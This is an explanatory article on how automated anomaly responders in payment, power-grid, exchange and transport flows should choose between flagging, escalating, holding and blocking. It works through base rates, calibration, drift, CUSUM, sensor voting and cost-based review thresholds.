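# When automated anomaly responders in payment, energy and transport flows should flag, escalate or block

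## What an anomaly responder is and what it can do

An anomaly responder is an automated system that monitors a flow of payments, trades, power or traffic and can act on that flow when something looks wrong. Banks use them to monitor transfers and card purchases, and stock exchanges use them to monitor prices. Grid companies protect transmission lines with relays that open a circuit breaker when the current goes out of bounds. Air traffic control centres and operators of driverless cars have their own versions. These systems developed separately, under different regulators and with different vocabularies, but in all of them the signal that triggers a response is often wrong, and acting on a wrong signal can do more damage than the suspected fault would have.

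Suppose a bank customer who pays rent, groceries and little else orders a transfer of £9,000 to an account she has never paid before. The bank's system has a few seconds to allow or stop it. A caller posing as a police officer may have talked her into the transfer, in which case she loses the money if it goes through. British regulators call this authorised push payment fraud because the victim gives the order herself. Or she may be buying a second-hand car from a seller who wants payment before handing over the keys, and she loses the car if the bank stops the transfer. The two cases can look identical in the bank's data, down to the amount and the age of the recipient's account.

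When settlement was slow, staff could sometimes recover a bad transfer the next morning. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) explains that instant payouts arrive within ten seconds, even on weekends, that nobody can recall them, and that any check that implicitly relied on the old delay stops working.

### Detector, rule and action

A responder has three parts: a detector, a decision rule and an action. The detector turns measurements into a signal. For example, a relay measures current, and a bank's model scores a transfer by comparing it with millions of earlier ones. When the reading or score crosses a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm, which means only that something may be wrong. The decision rule then selects a response, and it can consider the sum at stake or the harm a mistake would do as well as the strength of the alarm. The action is what then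 happens to the flow.

It is useful to distinguish the parts of a responder because each can fail on its own. If a bank has an excellent detector but refuses every payment above a certain score, a better detector will not fix the problems caused by that crude rule. British rules already distinguish an alarm from a reason to act. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), which applies to banks and other payment firms, an unusual payment is a reason to start asking questions but is not necessarily suspicious. The bank needs an objective, factual basis for suspecting fraud before it delays the payment.

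A false positive is an alarm, or an action that follows from one, where nothing was wrong, such as the car buyer's stopped transfer. A missed event is a bad transfer or a real fault that passes without an alarm. The base rate is the share of all events that are truly bad, whether or not they raise an alarm. It is tiny in most of these flows, since nearly all transfers are honest and nearly all power lines are healthy at any given moment, so a detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false positives (the arithmetic is in the next section). CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, likewise say in joint guidance on AI in industrial plant that operators should know what false positives to expect and how they compare with the base rate of real events.

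A cascade is a chain in which one protective action creates the conditions that trigger the next. For example, a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to neighbouring lines, and those overload in turn. Every relay in the chain may be working as its engineers intended, so cascades are hard to foresee by checking devices one at a time.

### Flag, escalate, hold, block

Flagging an event means recording or labelling it for later review while the flow continues. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and may leave a mark on the customer's record that raises her next score. When the alarm is true, the flag does not stop the loss of the £9,000. It becomes useful later, when several flagged transfers to one account show that the account belongs to a fraudster.

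Escalating means asking a named person or a higher system to decide within a stated time. A false alarm then uses up scarce attention. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that alarm errors add to operators' mental load, distract them and can cause further mistakes, so a needless escalation may make them handle the next genuine one worse. If the alarm is true, escalation protects nobody until the answer arrives. Meanwhile, the transfer either goes through or waits, and the designer must decide in advance what the responder does if no answer comes by the deadline.

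A hold stops one item or flow for a limited time, after which it goes ahead unless someone decides otherwise. For example, since 30 October 2024, British law has allowed a bank to delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The FCA expects the bank to use the time to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police, and to wait no longer than that requires. A false positive makes a payment late, with consequences that the bank may never see. Firms that answered the FCA's consultation described a shop that receives no money, assumes the customer has cancelled and keeps the goods, then receives the payment days later.

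Even when the suspicion is correct, a hold only gives the bank more time. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they still suspect fraud after the four days but have learned nothing new. The regulator replied that delaying a payment does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse it. The bank must then find separate grounds for refusal or release the payment.

To block is to refuse, freeze or disconnect until someone reverses the decision. A false positive therefore does harm until a person with the authority to undo the block notices it and accepts that it was a mistake. A wrongly frozen bank account can leave someone without wages or rent money for weeks. On a grid, a false block disconnects a healthy line just when it may be needed to support neighbouring lines. Even a correct block closes only one route. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that a victim who has come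 to trust the fraudster may make the payment through another bank. Persuading her during a hold may protect her better than refusing the payment, and the final guidance confirms that the rules allow banks to try this.

The four actions cannot simply be ranked from mild to severe, because their effects depend on the case. A flag alone does not stop a payment, so it is the mildest action a bank can take with a genuine car buyer but the most expensive one for a fraud victim whose money cannot be recovered.

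Who bears each cost also affects what the bank chooses. A British bank that delays a genuine payment owes the customer any interest or charges she directly incurs, such as a late fee on a credit card, but nothing for an investment she missed. If it passes a fraudulent payment, a separate rule in force since 7 October 2024 requires that the victim be reimbursed. The European Union plans similar rules. Its Payment Services Regulation would require real-time monitoring of instant transfers and link refunds to failures to monitor, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) adds that banks would have 15 business days to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank, subject to conditions. A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December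 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Such rules give banks a good reason to catch fraud, but also a reason to stop more honest payments, since the customer bears most of the cost of a stopped payment.

### How much time there is

The flows differ most in how long a responder can wait before waiting becomes the mistake.

| Flow and event | Time to act | What a person can still decide |
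|---|---|---|
| Power grid: short circuit on a line | Tens of milliseconds | The relay's settings, beforehand |
| Stock exchange: collapsing price | Seconds | How trading resumes after an automatic pause |
| Air traffic: two aircraft converging | A minute or two | Whether the alert is real, and which aircraft should turn |
| Payment under a hold | Hours to four business days | Whether to release or refuse, after talking to the customer |

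At 50 hertz, one cycle of alternating current lasts 20 milliseconds. A fast relay detects a short circuit in roughly one cycle, and the breaker needs a few more to open. A person takes about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to an expected signal, so the line is disconnected before an operator could react. Human judgement comes months earlier, when an engineer chooses the relay's settings. On an exchange, automatic rules also start the pause, and people get involved at the restart. An air traffic controller has time to look at the screen and speak to a pilot, but not to investigate why the alert went off. Only the bank employee with a held payment has time to gather new facts and weigh them before deciding.

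The time available to respond depends on more than the industry. An overloaded power line may take many minutes to overheat, which gives a control room time to reroute power. A driverless car has a fraction of a second to brake for a pedestrian, while the people managing the road have minutes to close a lane. A bank has seconds to respond to a £9,000 transfer if it lets the payment run, but days if it holds it. A hold can extend the time only where the flow can stop without harm. Money can sit in an account over a weekend, but a short circuit keeps burning during any delay, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

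This limits the common advice that a human should approve whatever an automated system does. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment without a person in the loop. They also caution that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some control systems, and that when systems act directly on equipment, trouble can escalate before operators notice. Together, these warnings imply that simple, fixed logic should make the fastest decisions, and that AI should make only those slow enough for a person to check. The agencies also want a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control.

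### What does this work in 2026

The oldest responders compare one measurement with one threshold. Many protective relays work this way, and so do the trading halts that exchanges impose when a price moves too far. They are quick and predictable, and an engineer can test them exhaustively. Their weakness is that they respond to a reading regardless of its cause, so a heavy but harmless load can trip a simple current relay just as a distant fault can.

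Machine-learned scores are used for flows where no single number separates good from bad. A fraud model is trained on past payments that investigators have labelled honest or fraudulent. It scores each new payment, and the bank chooses the scores at which it will flag, hold or refuse. The technique is well established. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) traces the automated scanning of security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of financial firms in a worldwide survey were using AI for fraud detection at pilot stage or beyond. In industrial plants, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies locally, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC. At the level above these controllers, models detect early signs of equipment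 trouble and alert operators, which amounts to flagging and escalating.

The newest anomaly responders are language-model agents, which are language models with access to tools. Such an agent can look up an account's history, write a case note or, if its owner allows, place a hold. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, identified the new risk as speed, "the ability for something to be done at pace". The same article cited a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial firms would be using AI agents by the end of 2026. By October 2026, 80% of the 105 British firms that completed the full questionnaire in a Bank of England and FCA survey already had them.

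DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported from the survey that 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Firms could fall into several of these groups. Only 2% had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. The 9% figure is only a rough guide to how many firms would let an agent hold or block a payment, because stopping a payment is different from initiating one. Garvey and colleagues found a similar gap between having agents and relying on them, with 52% of firms worldwide adopting them but 29% still running pilots.

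A report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit group, gives a much higher figure for autonomy. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, not far from the 46% in the regulators' survey whose agents act within preset rules. The Alliance probably counted as autonomy much of what the regulators counted as rule-following, though the two samples may also differ in ways that explain some of the difference.

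Suppliers' accounts warrant even more caution. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, has published case studies from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. One describes an agent in a working fraud contact centre that analyses calls in progress and shows warning signs to staff. A supplier's case study is decent evidence that a system exists, but it doesn't reliably show how often the warnings are right. Even by the supplier's account, this agent only informs staff and does not stop payments itself.

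Industrial control is further behind in using generative AI. Crichton and colleagues examined reported uses in 2024 and found no explicit example in the systems that run physical equipment, partly because operators feared causing errors there. CISA and ASD's ACSC now place language models mainly in the business networks above the plant, where the models may work on data exported from it. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

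## Working out how likely an alarm is to be true

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Its detector raises an alarm on 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. Even with these rates, most of the alarms are false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All payments | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

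Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are true, or about 8%. The calculation is a case of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. With F for fraud and A for an alarm, it reads:

P(F | A) = P(A | F) × P(F) / [P(A | F) × P(F) + P(A | not F) × P(not F)]

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely on a fraudulent payment as on an honest one (90% divided by 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90. They become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. The alarm is strong evidence, but fraud is still unlikely because it was so rare to begin with. The multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate.

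Catching every fraud would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of legitimate payments instead would raise it to 47%. The bank could reach a similar share (48%) with the unchanged detector by applying it only to a class of payments in which one in 100 is fraudulent, such as large transfers to new accounts. But the detector would probably work less well there, because legitimate transfers of that kind also look unusual.

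Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The example was a small installation that each day logs a million records and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detects every intrusion, it must flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it flags one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, and turned to studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

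### False-alarm shares in practice

Measuring the share of alarms that are true requires following up every alarm. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, did this after a troubled attempt to find parents who had moved abroad and were no longer entitled to Child Benefit, a regular payment to families. In 2025 it compared its records with airline data and suspended payments to 23,794 claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), 38% were ineligible. Another 59%, more than 14,000 claimants, either proved their eligibility or had payroll records showing they still worked in Britain. The remaining cases were still open.

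The matches were still far better than random selection, since HMRC estimates that fraud and error of all kinds account for 2.0% of Child Benefit spending. In a 2024 pilot, a higher share of matches, 54%, were ineligible. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision during the rollout to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. The rollout also searched five years of travel instead of one, which gave innocent anomalies more chances to appear.

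Protective relays on power grids have a much better record. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* reports misoperations in one region of the American grid as a share of all protection operations. On 138-kilovolt lines, the share ranged from 4.4% to 9.7% a year between 2020 and 2024. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a share of 4.3% across western North America in the last quarter of 2025, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports nearly 6% for a third region in 2024. These counts include relays that tripped late or failed to trip, so the share of false trips is somewhat lower. WECC regards those failures as more serious than false trips because the fault stays on the system longer.

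The base rate matters here too, because the share of false alarms can rise when real faults become rarer, even if the equipment hasn't changed. ReliabilityFirst found higher misoperation rates in the first and last quarters of the year, when relays have fewer occasions to operate. In the last quarter, for example, lightning and vegetation cause fewer outages. On 500- and 765-kilovolt lines, where protection also operates rarely, the rate ranged from about 12% to around 30%.

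### Checking whether scores are calibrated

Many detectors give each event a score between 0 and 1. The score can safely be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often events with that score turn out bad. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of AI in medicine, gives the usual example that predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be correct about 80% of the time.

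To check a fraud model, an analyst groups past payments by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that proved fraudulent. A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the plot as the average gap between score and fraud rate, with each group weighted by its size. When fraud is rare, nearly all payments score close to zero, so this error can be very small even if only one in ten payments scored at 0.6 is fraudulent. The analyst should therefore look most closely at the groups near the thresholds where the bank acts. Even a perfectly calibrated model may be useless for detecting fraud. If one in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate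 ones.

A common source of error is the mix of cases in the training data. Developers often train fraud models on samples with a far higher share of fraud than real traffic has, to give the model enough examples to learn from. Suppose half the payments in the sample were fraudulent and the model gives a payment a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

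Other distortions have no such simple correction, so analysts fit a curve that converts raw scores to observed frequencies. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied two standard methods to computer-security alerts. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the score rises. Both methods produce a probability that a designer can weigh against the downsides of acting. They don't improve the detector's ability to tell good events from bad, because they never reverse the order of any two scores.

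### Old thresholds and new traffic

A bank that sets its threshold on last year's payments assumes that this year's will look the same. The base rate is one thing that may change. In a fraud dataset used in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.13% and then rose to 3.75%. For a detector with the 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate used above, the fall would cut the share of alarms that are true from 80% to 74%.

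Changes in honest traffic can do more damage. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a system that checks ships' identities. Ships broadcast their identity by radio, and anyone with a transmitter can send a false one. The detector learns the small hardware quirks of known ships' transmitters and raises an alarm when a series of messages fits none of them. The researchers recorded traffic in the Bosphorus over 13 days and set the threshold so that 5% of the tests on known ships would give a false alarm. At least ten days later, the same threshold gave false alarms in 20.9% of these tests.

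The detector still ranked unknown ships above known ones almost as well as before, falling only from 0.967 to 0.956 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But known ships now had higher scores, so more of them crossed the fixed threshold. When the researchers reset the threshold using the first quarter of the new traffic, false alarms returned to 5.3%, and the detector still caught 88.8% of unknown ships. Most of the shift in scores was already present in traffic recorded as little as half an hour after the training data, although that comparison used different ships. If false alarms at the bank in the first example also grew fourfold, the share of alarms that are true would fall from 8% to about 2%.

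Resetting a threshold works when a detector's scores have shifted but still rank cases correctly. Fraud is harder, because criminals adapt to detection and police break up particular networks. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), a study of Bitcoin fraud, rescaling the scores did not fix a detector whose performance had collapsed. When rescaling fails in this way, the bank needs a new model.

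Collecting more data can also make a fixed threshold fail, even if nobody's behaviour changes. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses screening systems that raise an alarm when a person matches a set number of warning signs. Suppose a bank sets the threshold at five signs, and an honest customer has a 2% chance of showing any one of them. If the bank checks 50 independent signs, about 0.3% of honest customers reach five by chance. If it checks 250 and keeps the threshold at five, 56% reach it.

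How often to recalibrate depends partly on when true outcomes become known. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.071 to 0.081 when credit models scored later borrowers. Recalibration cut these to between 0.005 and 0.029, but it used outcomes that no lender would have had in time. Fraud victims may likewise take weeks to report a loss. Calibration error also does not always grow steadily with age. In one test, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that models predicted too few advertisement clicks on Sunday and Monday but too many by Wednesday. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped where the error was large, but sometimes made predictions worse elsewhere.

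A bank can monitor incoming data for drift without waiting for outcomes, but drift monitors also raise false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the population stability index, a widely used measure, gave false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when each day's batch held fewer than 200 cases. Small samples also cause problems when setting thresholds. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that when developers chose a threshold on a small random sample, the same detector caught different attacks from one run to the next.

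*An Uncertainty-Aware Resilience Micro-Agent for Causal Observability in the Computing Continuum* (De Silva, Lapkovskis and colleagues, 2026) describes a responder that repairs faults in small networked computers. It acts only if its diagnosis is sufficiently probable and the predicted effect of the repair fits the current readings. Otherwise it escalates to a larger computer. The second test is needed because a poorly calibrated model can be confident about the wrong cause. In experiments, the responder took no destructive actions and chose the right repair 62% of the time.

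### Waiting for more evidence

An alarm with an 8% chance of being true is a weak reason to block an account, but the account's next few payments may show whether it is true. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting for the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

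The classic method for deciding how long to wait is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output. For each new observation, the responder calculates how much more likely that observation would be if something were wrong than if all were normal. This is the likelihood ratio again. The responder takes its natural logarithm, which is positive when the observation looks bad and negative when it looks normal, and adds it to a running total:

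S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln[P(observation | bad) / P(observation | normal)])

The total never goes below zero, and the responder raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Suppose four observations contribute +0.8, −1.1, +1.5 and +0.9. The total goes to 0.8, then to 0 (instead of −0.3), then to 1.5 and 2.4. Without the reset at zero, an account with years of normal payments would build up a large negative total, and a fraudster who took it over could do a lot of harm before the total became positive.

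In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that if the observations are independent and the two probabilities are right, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h observations. He also showed that the delay in detecting a real change is about h divided by the average evidence each observation adds once something is wrong. This evidence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

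If each bad observation in a flow adds 0.5 nats on average, h must be about 9.2 to keep false alarms to at most one in 10,000 observations, and detection takes about 18 observations. For one in a million, h rises to 13.8 and the delay to about 28 observations. Waiting for ten more observations therefore makes false alarms 100 times rarer. This is worthwhile if observations arrive every millisecond. For an account that receives two payments a day, however, detection would take 14 days instead of nine, and the money may be gone by then.

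In the ship study, which used a variant of CUSUM, theory predicted the detection delay well but greatly underestimated how often false alarms would occur. The formula for delay gave 16.9 radio messages, and Abdul Razak and colleagues measured 16.4, or between half a minute and three minutes of traffic. At a threshold of 11.4, the guarantee for their method was at least 21,000 messages between false alarms, but they measured about 108. Messages from known ships had drifted towards the suspicious end of the scale, so the total fell back to zero more slowly and chance runs reached the threshold more often. A designer can use the formulas to compare options, but should set the threshold h from recent traffic.

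Waiting was still worthwhile because, with false alarms held at 5%, the detector that added up evidence across messages caught 85.3% of unknown ships, while one that judged each message separately caught 65.9%. CUSUM can also monitor calibration. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) presents a chart that accumulates evidence that events no longer occur at the predicted rate, and needs only the predictions and the outcomes.

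### Voting sensors and shared causes

When there is no time to wait, a responder can compare simultaneous readings from several sensors. Industrial safety systems often use two-out-of-three voting. A chemical reactor, for example, may have three pressure sensors connected to a shutdown valve that closes when at least two of them read too high. A single faulty sensor then can't stop the plant or prevent a necessary shutdown.

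Suppose each of the three sensors has a 1% chance of a false trip in a given period. If the sensors are independent, the chance that at least two trip falsely is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If each sensor misses 10% of real emergencies, the two-out-of-three vote misses 2.8%. A system with only two sensors, both of which had to trip, would have a lower chance of a false trip (0.01%) but would miss 19% of emergencies.

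The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the sensors trip falsely independently of each other. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false trips come from a cause that affects all three, such as a power surge or a blockage in a shared pipe. That cause alone produces a false shutdown 0.1% of the time. Independent false trips, now 0.9% per sensor, add about 0.02%, for a total of about 0.12%, four times the figure for fully independent sensors. Adding more sensors of the same kind would not remove the 0.1%. People can also introduce shared causes. ReliabilityFirst attributed 39% of relay misoperations to human errors such as wrong settings, and an engineer can copy a wrong setting to many relays. Identical power supplies that count voltage dips can also all reach their limit at once.

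HMRC's false alarms had a shared cause of this kind. Its first rollout used only flight data, so a family from Northern Ireland who flew abroad, returned through Ireland and crossed the land border seemed never to have come home. The same could happen to people who returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. Checking a second set of airline records would have repeated the error, but checking payroll records could expose it because they come from employers. A late payroll check cleared 5,327 claimants. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC had removed this check from the start of the process because it judged the work too complicated for its temporary staff. HMRC has since restored the check and added sea and rail crossings to the travel data.

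Combining probabilities from several models requires the same care. Suppose two calibrated models each give a payment a 50% chance of being fraudulent, when the base rate is one in 1,000. Each model's evidence multiplies the odds of fraud by 999. If the two pieces of evidence are unrelated, the combined odds are 999 to 1 and fraud is almost certain. If both models relied on the same new account number, the probability is still 50%. The title of a 2026 paper, *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, describes the general problem.

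### People who exploit the detector

Unlike a faulty sensor, a fraudster can set off alarms on purpose, by choosing how payments look. If someone caused 10,000 extra alarms with harmless payments, the bank in the first example would have almost twice as many to review, and the share of true ones would drop from 8% to about 4%. Axelsson cites a warning from 1948 that guards respond less carefully to an alarm when they are used to false ones. The bank should therefore investigate a surge in alarms as an event in itself, and be wary of raising the threshold just to clear the queue.

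Attackers can also stay just below the threshold, which is easiest when the rule is a fixed amount that outsiders can discover. CUSUM makes this harder because many slightly suspicious payments can together trigger an alarm. Attackers can still avoid an alarm by keeping the average evidence below zero, but they must then behave much like honest customers, which may limit how much they can steal. CUSUM offers no protection if the detector measures the wrong things. Random checks on payments that raised no alarm can show what the detector is missing and provide outcomes for recalibration.

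Attackers can also influence what the detector treats as normal. Axelsson noted this weakness in self-learning systems, and the threshold reset in the ship study shares it. An impostor who transmitted while the researchers were collecting new traffic would count as a known ship and push the threshold up. Without resets, false alarms increase as traffic drifts, but each reset gives an attacker a chance to raise the threshold. A cautious operator would use only traffic confirmed as genuine by other means, cap how far one reset can move the threshold, and have a person examine any larger change.

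## Setting the thresholds between flagging, escalating and blocking

An alarm with an 8% chance of being correct may justify a block or no action, depending on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a missed fraud costs £1,000 and a wrongful block costs £50. If the bank passes the payment, the expected cost is 8% of £1,000, or £80. If it blocks the payment, the expected cost is 92% of £50, or £46. Blocking is cheaper, even though 92 of every 100 blocked payments would be legitimate.

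### The two-action threshold

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C the cost of a wrongful block and L the loss that a correct block averts. Passing has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

In the example, the threshold is 50/1,050, or about 0.048. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for any choice between two actions and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. A threshold of 0.5 is correct only when both mistakes cause equal losses.

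C is how much worse the outcome is if the bank blocks an honest payment instead of passing it, and L is how much worse it is if the bank passes a fraudulent payment instead of blocking it. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from shifting baselines, and recommends measuring them all from the position just before the decision. L is smaller than the payment if the bank could recover some of the money later. This reduction is small on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where the central bank's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims in 2025, according to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026).

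Since L grows with the payment, the threshold should fall as the amount rises. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves a payment of x dollars, it loses x if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is honest. C is then 20 + 0.02x and L is 20 + x. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

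### Adding a human reviewer

A system that is unsure can also decline to decide. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for this in pattern recognition, where rejecting more cases, or leaving them undecided, results in fewer errors. If all errors cause the same loss, the system should reject a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. In a bank, a rejected case goes to a person, so rejecting a case amounts to escalating it.

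Suppose a review costs £10 and the reviewer is always right. For a payment with fraud probability p, the expected cost is £1,000 × p for passing, £10 for reviewing and £50 × (1 − p) for blocking. Passing is cheapest below p = 0.01, where the expected fraud loss reaches £10. Blocking is cheapest above p = 0.8, where the expected cost of a wrongful block falls below £10. Between those points reviewing is cheapest, so the bank should escalate. In the earlier example of a million payments, the detector raised 10,890 alarms, of which 900 were true. Passing all of them would cost £900,000, blocking them all £499,500 and reviewing them all £108,900.

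The threshold for flagging is lower than the threshold for review. If a flag costs 50p to record and check later, and flagging a fraudulent payment prevents £200 of further losses by helping to expose the recipient's account, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of fraud, p, is above 0.0025. If reviews and blocks leave the same record at the same cost, the other thresholds stay the same. The bank would then pass payments without a flag up to 0.0025, flag them up to 0.01, review them up to 0.8 and block the rest.

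The blocking threshold is sensitive to the cost of a wrongful block. If that cost is £400 instead of £50, for instance because the customer misses a rent payment, blocking starts at 0.975. The lower threshold stays at 0.01 because it depends only on the costs of reviews and missed fraud.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same pair of thresholds to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. It assigns a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. With these values, a forecast of a safe day should go to an expert if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a forecast of a warm day if that chance is above 33%.

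Their results also show how hard it is to apply a threshold as low as 1%. They compared Chow's rule, which used the model's own confidence, with an estimator that combined six signals of possible error. The estimator ranked forecasts by their risk of error slightly better, but it cost 0.567 a day against 0.416 for Chow's rule, and sent 44% of days for review instead of 31%. It had only 1,195 days of data from which to learn to estimate a risk as small as 1%.

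### When reviewers are wrong or overloaded

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability a and a review costs R, the full expected cost of escalating is

R + (1 − a) × [p × L + (1 − p) × C]

If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, blocking starts at p = 0.38 instead of 0.8. At p = 0.5, for example, a review costs about £36 (the £10 fee plus about £26 from the reviewer's errors), while blocking without a review costs £25.

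Reviewers may be much less reliable at catching scams in which the victim orders the payment herself, since the victim may vouch for it. Zeimarani and colleagues had no measurements to draw on for their simulation of Pix, so they assumed that analysts stop 55% of such scams that reach them and wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments. In the running example, those rates would make review worthwhile only when the chance of a scam is between about 2% and 8%. Above that range, a reviewer's approval is too weak as evidence to justify passing the payment. If a payment has a 30% chance of being a scam and this reviewer clears it, the chance falls only to about 17%, far above the 4.8% threshold beyond which blocking is better than passing.

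Overload narrows the review range from both ends. When a queue forms, each new case delays the others, so a review costs more than the reviewer's time. If that cost rises from £10 to £40, review is worthwhile only for payments with a fraud probability between 0.04 and 0.2. Payments between 0.01 and 0.04 now pass unchecked, so the bank misses more fraud. Those between 0.2 and 0.8 become cheaper to block than to review, so it also blocks more honest customers.

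| Situation | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful block £50, review £10 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Wrongful block £400, review £10 | 0.01 | 0.975 |
| Wrongful block £50, review £40 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Wrongful block £400, review £40 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| As the first row, reviewer right 95% of the time | 0.013 | 0.38 |
| As the first row, reviewer stops 55% of scams and refuses 3% of honest payments | 0.021 | 0.077 |

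In the first situation, a review is never worthwhile if it costs more than about £48, because passing or blocking is always cheaper. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments where a system either accepted a language model's answer or sent the question to an expert. The system sent fewer questions as the experts' backlog grew, and none once a review cost more than a wrong answer.

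Yu and colleagues show that reviewers who can handle only a fixed number of cases should take those where a review saves the most. In the running example, these are the payments near p = 0.048, where passing and blocking are equally expensive and a review saves about £38. At p = 0.5 a review saves only £15, because blocking is already a fairly good choice. A team that works down its list from the highest score therefore starts with cases where a review saves less.

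It also matters which analyst takes which case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than all the others, simple systems for handing over decisions would send that analyst everything, rather than just the hardest cases, where they are most useful. The system in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) allocates cases within each analyst's workload limit. It cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods, though the nine analysts in each team were simulated.

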